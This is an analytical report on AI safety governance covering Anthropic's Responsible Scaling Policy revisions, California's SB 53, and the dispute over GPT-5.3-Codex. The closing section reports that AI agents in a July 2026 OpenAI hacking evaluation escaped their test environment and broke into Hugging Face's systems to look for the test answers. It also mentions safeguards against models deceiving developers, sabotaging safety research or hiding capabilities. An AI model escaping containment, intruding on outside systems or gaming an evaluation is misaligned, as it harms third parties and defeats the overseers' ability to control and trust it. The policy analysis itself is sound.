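In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangerous abilities that a model might develop and the safeguards the company would then need. No law required this, and no other AI developer had yet published a safety framework of this kind. Anthropic both assessed the risk and decided which safeguards were needed, whereas banks used their own models to measure risk but regulators decided how much capital they needed as a result.

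### How the original promises worked

Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what much more capable models would require.

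Anthropic would have to stop if the safeguards were not ready in time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until the company had measures that kept the risk acceptable.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how the policy's escape clause changed between versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, from October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The 2024 condition was much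 easier to meet than the 2023 one because several companies were competing at the frontier.

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and later joined Anthropic to work on its policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He expected companies to hurry with their safeguards because missing a public standard would be embarrassing, and he wanted governments to have tested practices they could copy. But he accepts that people easily came to believe Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

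### What the policy changed inside the company

Karnofsky believes the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Engineers had to run the filters in the live product at a reasonable cost, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, and partners that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Many of them had other priorities, but a published goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to cooperate. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky advised on the project he is judging, but the filters cost money and annoyed customers, and Anthropic adopted them before California had a law on the subject.

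The policy also led Anthropic to direct some effort in questionable ways. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic concentrated on a few security measures, especially a limit on how fast data can leave its servers. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it took attention away from the many small, "unsexy" improvements that help against all sorts of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 had to stop a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 had to cover. It argued that a would-be bioterrorist was more likely to trick the public model than to steal it. That is plausible, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it activated the safeguards, and it should expect suspicion for narrowing a standard just as it took effect.

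Anthropic's first policy required a full round of evaluations every three months. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this schedule forced teams to test frequently at the expense of testing well. Anthropic (2026) also reported that it had finished one round three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months.

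The incentives were worse at the higher levels. Staff generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve this within two years unless it paused development, possibly for years. If the company declared that a model had crossed the relevant threshold, it would have to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. The same incentive led German banks to underestimate default risk, but at Anthropic it arose without a regulator.

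Evaluations were too imprecise to show whether the biological risk from Claude models was high or low. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished.

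A threshold for AI research caused similar trouble. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised, and abolished the threshold two weeks later.

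### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. The table compares it with the previous version.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop training or release if the required safeguards are not ready | No general promise to stop |
| Future safeguards | Anthropic's own commitments, for two levels beyond current models | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
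| Security against state-backed hackers | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at the level of a junior researcher | One threshold, at a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| Kinds of weapon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

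Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its competitors did. Other promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Judging either condition requires evidence about rivals' unreleased models that Anthropic will rarely have. Karnofsky regards these conditional promises mainly as a signal of intentions.

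Risk Reports are the most useful addition. They cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and in them Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its case about misaligned models as eight numbered claims, so a critic can point to the one that seems wrong. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the report must be approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to hold itself accountable.

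The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether these conditions are met. Karnofsky explains that few organisations have the necessary expertise and independence, and that an unreasonable reviewer could do a lot of damage by criticising material that the company cannot discuss in public. He concedes that the threshold should ideally have been lower.

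The roadmap contains public goals that Anthropic grades itself on, with no promise to delay a model if it misses one. One goal was to find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026. Anthropic had rated its confidence in this goal as only moderate, which suggests that the early finish was not simply the result of setting an easy goal.

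### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argued mainly that if it stopped to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and a RAND report's finding that protection against the most capable states was not yet possible.

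Karnofsky put more weight on the distorted incentives. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and denied that it was a reluctant response to political disappointment. He argued that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and that staff who find a rule unreasonable will follow its letter and ignore its purpose. He also thought that a policy like this would not lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own, and that it was better to admit this.

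Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. But they pointed out that the old promise made it more embarrassing to release a dangerous model, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also thought a company that blames competition should push harder for regulation than Anthropic was. This last point is their best criticism, since a law that binds every developer is the obvious remedy for the problem Anthropic described.

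Others were harsher. One commenter on Karnofsky's post had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, but was sadder that Karnofsky also seemed to be shirking responsibility for regulation. In Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a reporter had already asked what a commitment means if a company can reverse it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had a defined process for changes, in which the board approves them after consulting the trust. That process makes changes slow, as Karnofsky's year of effort suggests, but it involves only people within Anthropic's own governance.

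### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic changed the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.2 let the trust request an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons so that it now depends on whether a model can replace the few experts able to develop them. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public Risk Report, but it also limited access to the complete report, which now goes to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

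The threshold for AI research changed twice. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant a doubling in the rate at which AI improves, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. The change makes sense because Anthropic wanted to catch the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, but it also made the threshold harder to reach, just as JPMorgan's new model made it harder for the bank to breach its limit.

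Unlike JPMorgan, Anthropic then announced that it had reached the limit. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress.

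Karnofsky had predicted that it would be easier to be honest once such an announcement no longer meant an automatic pause, and the announcement is some evidence that he was right. It may also have mattered that Anthropic made it in a share prospectus, since American investors can sue a company for leaving an important risk out of one.

Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). At the end of November, he announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports a delay in training. The pause in releases came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and no published rule determines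 when releases will resume.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve future ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay could grow over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the plan to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Over six generations of models, the waiting periods would total only twelve weeks.

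### Other companies' frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe AI risks, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* still lists the Seoul agreement, which is hard to reconcile with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

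The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Williams and Freund also count 12 companies with frameworks, including Anthropic, so at least four of the Seoul signatories had not published one by early 2026.

In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 AI safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify the level of AI capability at which the company would pause. The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company could raise its score without changing its practices.

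The AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute, 2025) also looks at conduct. A panel of experts grades companies using public documents and a survey. Asked in the survey whether its whistleblowing policy was public, Anthropic replied that it expected to share more in the near future. In the winter 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over much more capable AI.

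Companies have both loosened and tightened their commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, much as Anthropic had done the year before. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extended its safety reviews to some internal deployments. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their promises without adopting its reporting.

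### A separate document for the regulator

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, although it could have submitted its existing policy. It published the framework on 19 December 2025, before any other major AI company had detailed its plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

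The compliance framework covers more kinds of danger than version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which followed two months later. Both documents cover chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by AI models. According to Anthropic's summary, the framework also covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic left out of version 3.0. It describes how the company responds to safety incidents as well. The two documents define catastrophe differently because Anthropic uses the statutory definition only for compliance.

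The voluntary policy goes further than the compliance framework on how the company makes decisions. It includes the roadmap, the trust's power to call for an outside review, the promises about competitors, and the recommendations for the industry. None of these appear in Anthropic's summary of the compliance framework, nor does any condition under which the company would stop training a model. Anthropic describes the voluntary policy as its view of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law.

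This arrangement is convenient for Anthropic because it can revise its most ambitious promises without changing the document that California enforces. It may also be good for safety, since the company can experiment with practices such as a public Risk Report without worrying about a fine for a missed deadline.

### Does enforcement make companies promise less?

Coglianese and Lazer's model suggests that it should, because a company can avoid fines by promising only what it is sure to keep.

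Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which seems consistent with the law having prompted the change. But Karnofsky had started pushing for the change seven months before California passed the law. Anthropic had also loosened the policy in 2024, and OpenAI added its clause about rivals before any American statute made such frameworks enforceable. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic supported fines for developers that break their published commitments.

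The changes themselves also suggest that competition played a role. Anthropic gave up or made conditional its promises to pause and to maintain expensive security, both of which can weaken a company's position in the market. It mostly kept its cheaper procedural promises, such as an anonymous channel for reporting violations, and strengthened some of them. A lawyer worried about fines would probably have loosened the procedural promises first, because missed deadlines and missing documents are easy to prove. On this evidence, competition and the bad incentives of the old thresholds explain version 3.0 better than the law does. Fear of enforcement more likely explains why there are two documents.

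A researcher could separate the effects of competition and fear of fines by comparing how Anthropic words the same promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy and in its compliance framework, much as Behn and colleagues compared German banks' estimates for the same borrower. Competition should weaken the promise in both documents, whereas fear of fines should weaken it mainly in the compliance framework. A researcher could also track promises that don't affect competition, such as answering an employee's safety complaint within ten days. If companies replace "ten days" with "promptly" after the first fine under SB 53, competition is unlikely to be the reason. Drafts with lawyers' comments would be better evidence, but probably only a court or a regulator could obtain them.

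The form of the law should matter too. A law that punishes companies for leaving out known dangers encourages them to disclose more, as may have happened with the share prospectus. A legislature could also set minimum contents for every framework, so that a company could not escape the duty by making its framework vaguer.

### What the law has changed so far

Anthropic says that SB 53 formalised practices that it and other developers already followed. The law has therefore probably changed little of what the company does. But Anthropic also argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning these practices as competition intensified. That is a reasonable hope, but the law did not protect the pause commitment, which Anthropic dropped openly and in a different document. Legislation may have had more influence on Risk Reports. Williams and Freund note that these contain much the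 same information as the regular reports that California and the European Union require, so Anthropic might have had to prepare some of it anyway. The November pause went beyond anything in SB 53, though Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a first move towards legislation he was proposing.

There is no sign yet that SB 53 has damaged Anthropic's safety work. The distortions Karnofsky described came from the company's own rules. But a legislature could easily reproduce them by copying the original policy and ordering a developer to stop whenever it finds its own model dangerous. If the state wants an automatic pause, someone other than the developer should decide whether the model is dangerous enough to trigger it.

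The strongest argument that regulatory capture occurred is that Anthropic's policy helped shape the laws that now apply to Anthropic. Karnofsky had intended company policies to feed into regulation, and he observes that legislators find it much easier to require what developers already do. The companies had the only examples legislators could use, so legal requirements tend to stay close to what the companies have already found affordable.

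Anthropic has asked for stronger rules than these. In version 3.4 of its policy, it recommends that third parties decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate, and in June 2026 it urged Congress not to override state laws without a rigorous federal system to replace them. Currently, a reviewer can publish a disagreement but cannot make the company act on it, and the published evidence may be incomplete. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers wrote that they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. The company's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

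## California's SB 53: the duty to publish a safety framework and follow it

California's Attorney General can sue a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework. Until SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, a company that did this mainly risked its reputation. But the company still writes the framework and can change it without anyone's approval.

### What a company has to write

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In September 2025 the San Francisco Public Press listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as companies the law would cover. A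 model trained with fewer operations is outside the law however capable it is, which will matter more as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power.

A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of causing a catastrophe, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights. The framework must also explain how the company handles risks from using models internally, such as a model getting around its oversight. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

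The statute sets no required level of safety. It doesn't specify how much help with a weapon is too much, which tests to run, or when to delay a release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September 2025 analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), that developers only had to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could probably satisfy the requirement about outside assessors by writing that it seldom uses them. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, found that in November 2026 California still had no standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

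The company must also follow the framework it publishes. If Halden, the invented developer, promises a six-week laboratory trial before each release, it breaks the law by skipping the trial. If it promises only "appropriate testing", the two-day exam will probably satisfy the law.

Halden could also drop the trial from its framework. A developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification doesn't need an official's approval. The wording seems to let a developer change its framework a few weeks before publishing the new version.

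### What the state can see and punish

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from its published documents if it explains in general terms what it removed and why. SB 53 gives no official a right to inspect the removed material, but the developer must keep it for five years, so the Attorney General could ask for it in a lawsuit.

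The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it reports to the office. These summaries are confidential. They may be the most useful information the law produces, since outsiders otherwise know very little about unreleased models. But the duty covers only assessments the company has made, so a company can reduce what it must report by doing fewer assessments.

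Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework may not be liable for misleading the public but may still be liable for breaking the framework.

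The law's special protection for whistleblowers covers employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies, a group that does not include, for example, contractors who test models.

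California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal acts. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that releasing a model in breach of company policy might not be illegal, so an employee who reported it might have no protection. Since SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its framework, an engineer in any department can now report a skipped test as a violation of law. This gain depends on the framework being specific enough for the engineer to recognise a violation.

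The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. SB 53 penalises missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the developer's own framework. It doesn't penalise causing deaths, so the San Francisco Public Press's figure of $20,000 a life, which is the maximum penalty divided by 50 deaths, doesn't reflect how the law works. A developer whose model contributed to 50 deaths would owe no penalty under SB 53 if it had followed its framework and reported the deaths on time, although the victims' families might sue under other laws.

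A $1 million fine won't persuade a company to delay a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so the total for a long breach could be much higher. Bad publicity is probably still the greater deterrent, as Blankenburg found with German product tests, and a lawsuit by the state would attract a lot of it.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had proposed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would have had to put safety protocols in place before training began, be able to shut their models down, and hire an outside auditor. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the list of covered models. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the penalty could have reached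 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

SB 1047 passed both chambers, but 165 companies and organisations opposed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it was not based on evidence about where the technology was heading. SB 53 does not address the first objection. It uses the same threshold for computing power, and its revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from most of the duties.

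To address the second objection, Newsom commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, which took no position on any bill. They recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so the state should have them disclose what they know, and outsiders should check it. The report treated these checks as essential, partly because developers do not fully understand the risks of their own models. The Carnegie Endowment describes a similar shift in state bills after the veto, with bills in California, New York and Michigan putting more weight on transparency and less on liability.

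SB 53 was at its strongest in July 2025. The table compares that version with the law that Newsom signed on 29 September. The July version includes the amendments set out that month in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

| Subject | July 2025 | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Who can change which companies the law covers | The Attorney General | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
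| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Assessments of risk from internal deployment | Published | Confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services |
| A model crosses one of the company's own danger thresholds for the first time | The company tells the Attorney General | No report required |
| Release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk | The company publishes its reasons | The company publishes a summary of its assessment |
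| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblowers with special protection | Employees and contractors | Employees with certain safety duties |

The audits would have checked whether the company had followed its framework and whether the framework was clear enough for anyone to draw meaningful conclusions from it. The committee compared a developer without an auditor to a student grading her own exam. It delayed the requirement until 2030 because there were few qualified auditors. Amendments in early September removed the requirement altogether and narrowed the definition of a reportable incident, a change that would matter the following summer.

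### Who asked for what

The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the changes came out of discussions that included the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener negotiated with TechNet, a trade association. Wiener's staff would not tell the newspaper who had asked for particular edits, and nobody claimed responsibility for removing the audits.

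Anthropic supported the bill and praised it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. OpenAI wrote to Newsom that the state should treat companies that complied with federal or international frameworks as compliant with state law. OpenAI got a small part of this, since the Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but only for incident reporting.

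TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association jointly thanked the legislature for the improvements in the September text but still opposed the bill unless it changed further. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, no special whistleblower rules for AI, and coverage based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They got none of these changes. They had a good argument about size, because the governor's experts had warned that small companies can build dangerous models.

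KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* shows how some reporters saw the result. Most of the amendments favoured the companies, and the public can't find out who wrote them. But Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill by Senator Wiener the year before, and Wiener needed his signature on this one. Giving up audits that would not start for four years was an ordinary compromise in that position. The companies also failed to get several things they asked for, and one change went against them by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50. On the available evidence, the industry had a lot of influence over SB 53 but did not control it.

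The compromise still weakened the reasoning behind the law, because the legislature removed much of the verification but left most of the provisions that rely on trusting developers. Checking developers' compliance now depends mainly on the Attorney General, employees who speak up, and outsiders who read the published documents closely.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A group of outside readers found a possible violation within six weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, bars the company from releasing a model rated "high" risk in an area such as cybersecurity until safeguards are in place.

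GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, it passed the company's thresholds on three kinds of test by solving professional hacking puzzles, finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, and carrying out attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI noted that the simulated network lacked the defences of a well-protected target, so the results did not prove that the model was High. But they meant that OpenAI could not rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution, including automated monitoring and limiting some advanced abilities to trusted users.

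Those safeguards were meant to stop people from misusing the model. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that the framework also required safeguards against the model itself, in case it deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

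The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring the extra safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI read it as requiring them only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify it.

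OpenAI's reading makes some sense as a way to think about the danger. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of what it is doing after an hour is less likely to get out of control than one that can work alone for weeks. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. He thought OpenAI had failed to follow or update its plan before the release and was now blaming the wording.

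The evidence about autonomy is weaker than OpenAI's conclusion suggests. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It used substitute tests, and its own experts confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. In the system card, OpenAI advertises the new model's ability to take on "long-running tasks", although by autonomy it may have meant something more demanding in its framework than a long coding job.

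OpenAI also treated its uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It assumed the model had a High level of hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but it concluded that the model did not have enough autonomy to matter even though it could not measure autonomy properly. There may be good technical reasons for this difference, but OpenAI described only the hacking assumption as a precaution, and its less cautious conclusion about autonomy meant it did not have to apply a set of safeguards.

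The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The complaint does not appear to have led to any public enforcement action, so there is no official answer about which reading was right.

### Writing the rule and interpreting it

When a company disputes the meaning of an unclear regulation, a court can look at what the legislature was trying to achieve, and the company has no special authority on that. But OpenAI wrote the sentence in dispute here, so it can claim to know what the sentence was intended to mean. It also chose the tests for autonomy, and its own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. OpenAI had therefore decided what the rule required and whether the model met the conditions before anyone outside the company could object.

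The Attorney General could challenge all of this in court. If OpenAI misinterpreted its framework, its good faith should not protect it from a charge of violating the framework. But SB 53 has no rule for how a judge should interpret an unclear framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a judge could do the same here. That would give companies a reason to write clearer frameworks or promise less in them.

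In this dispute, the July 2025 version would probably have required OpenAI to tell the Attorney General that a model had crossed one of its thresholds, so the state would not have had to learn this from a press release or a watchdog. From 2030, an auditor would also have had to consider whether the framework's wording was clear, ideally before a release depended on it.

Even a strict reading would have constrained OpenAI only slightly. It could have amended the framework before the release to require both conditions, published the change with a justification, and released the same model on the same day. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's demands as little more than choosing your own plan and being honest about it. An open amendment would still have been better than a clarification in a system card, because critics could have judged it as a change of policy.

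### The same duty in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on frameworks that the companies write. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks, and lists both measures alongside SB 53.

The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 was tougher than California's on enforcement. The state could have fined a developer up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a repeat violation. Officials could also have inspected most of the passages a company removed from the public version of its framework, which would have helped them check the company's claims. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill, and the final law has lower fines and is closer to California's.

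If a company operates in all three states, officials in each may read the same sentence of its framework. This gives the company a reason to use one carefully worded document everywhere. California's Attorney General or officials in the other two states might eventually reject the company's interpretation, and one public rejection could influence the other states.

### What implementation has left open

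In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), largely agrees. It argues that SB 53 is valuable mainly as a source of evidence for future laws and should not be the final step in governing advanced AI. California still needs better ways to evaluate models, more information about serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that might automate AI research.

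The study lists several questions that California has yet to settle, including how detailed a framework should be. The Codex dispute centred on that question, but SB 53 gives no agency the power to settle it by regulation. The Attorney General could argue in court that a vague framework fails to "describe" the company's approach. Unless that argument succeeds or the legislature amends the law, developers will keep deciding how much detail to give.

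Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also say that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. This overstates what SB 53 does as signed, since it gives officials more to read but few powers to investigate. Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who were both involved in the study, had leading roles in the expert report that proposed the approach. They are therefore not neutral judges of it, and the study's praise for the law's design is less persuasive than its recommendations for improvement.

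There is little public evidence that SB 53 has changed how developers test or release models. The legislature noted that the major companies already had frameworks, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with the safeguards it considered sufficient. The confidential summaries and reporting channels are probably new for at least some companies, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have affected a decision. The state's first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers, due from January 2027, will combine and anonymise the cases. The law requires no report on whether companies follow their frameworks.

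There is also no good evidence yet that the law has made safety work worse, although the Codex dispute gave companies' lawyers reasons to be less open. OpenAI admitted that its wording was ambiguous and that it could not measure autonomy directly, and its critics used those admissions. A cautious lawyer might advise the next company to admit less and to put "in conjunction with" into its framework from the start. A new version of a framework that added conditions to each promise but no new reasoning about the danger would be a sign of this. However, OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after AI agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, an incident that the law did not cover, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company now supports a stronger law.

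Regulatory capture is the more immediate danger. The field is small, so experts move between the groups involved. Since working on the Carnegie study, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI, and one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries. That last move could help the state judge what companies send it. But public control of SB 53 depends on an official who is willing to disagree with a developer about its own framework. The Attorney General could have published an interpretation of OpenAI's disputed sentence without seeking a fine. Even an interpretation that favoured OpenAI would have shown other developers that the state judges frameworks independently.

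## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: an incident the reporting laws did not clearly cover

California's SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks, but it defines which incidents they must report. A frontier developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois use the same definition. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face's systems. It was doubtful whether any of the three laws required OpenAI to report the incident.

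### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and ran them as agents, which work through long tasks with software tools and little supervision. The test environment had no direct internet access, but some of the agents got out. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

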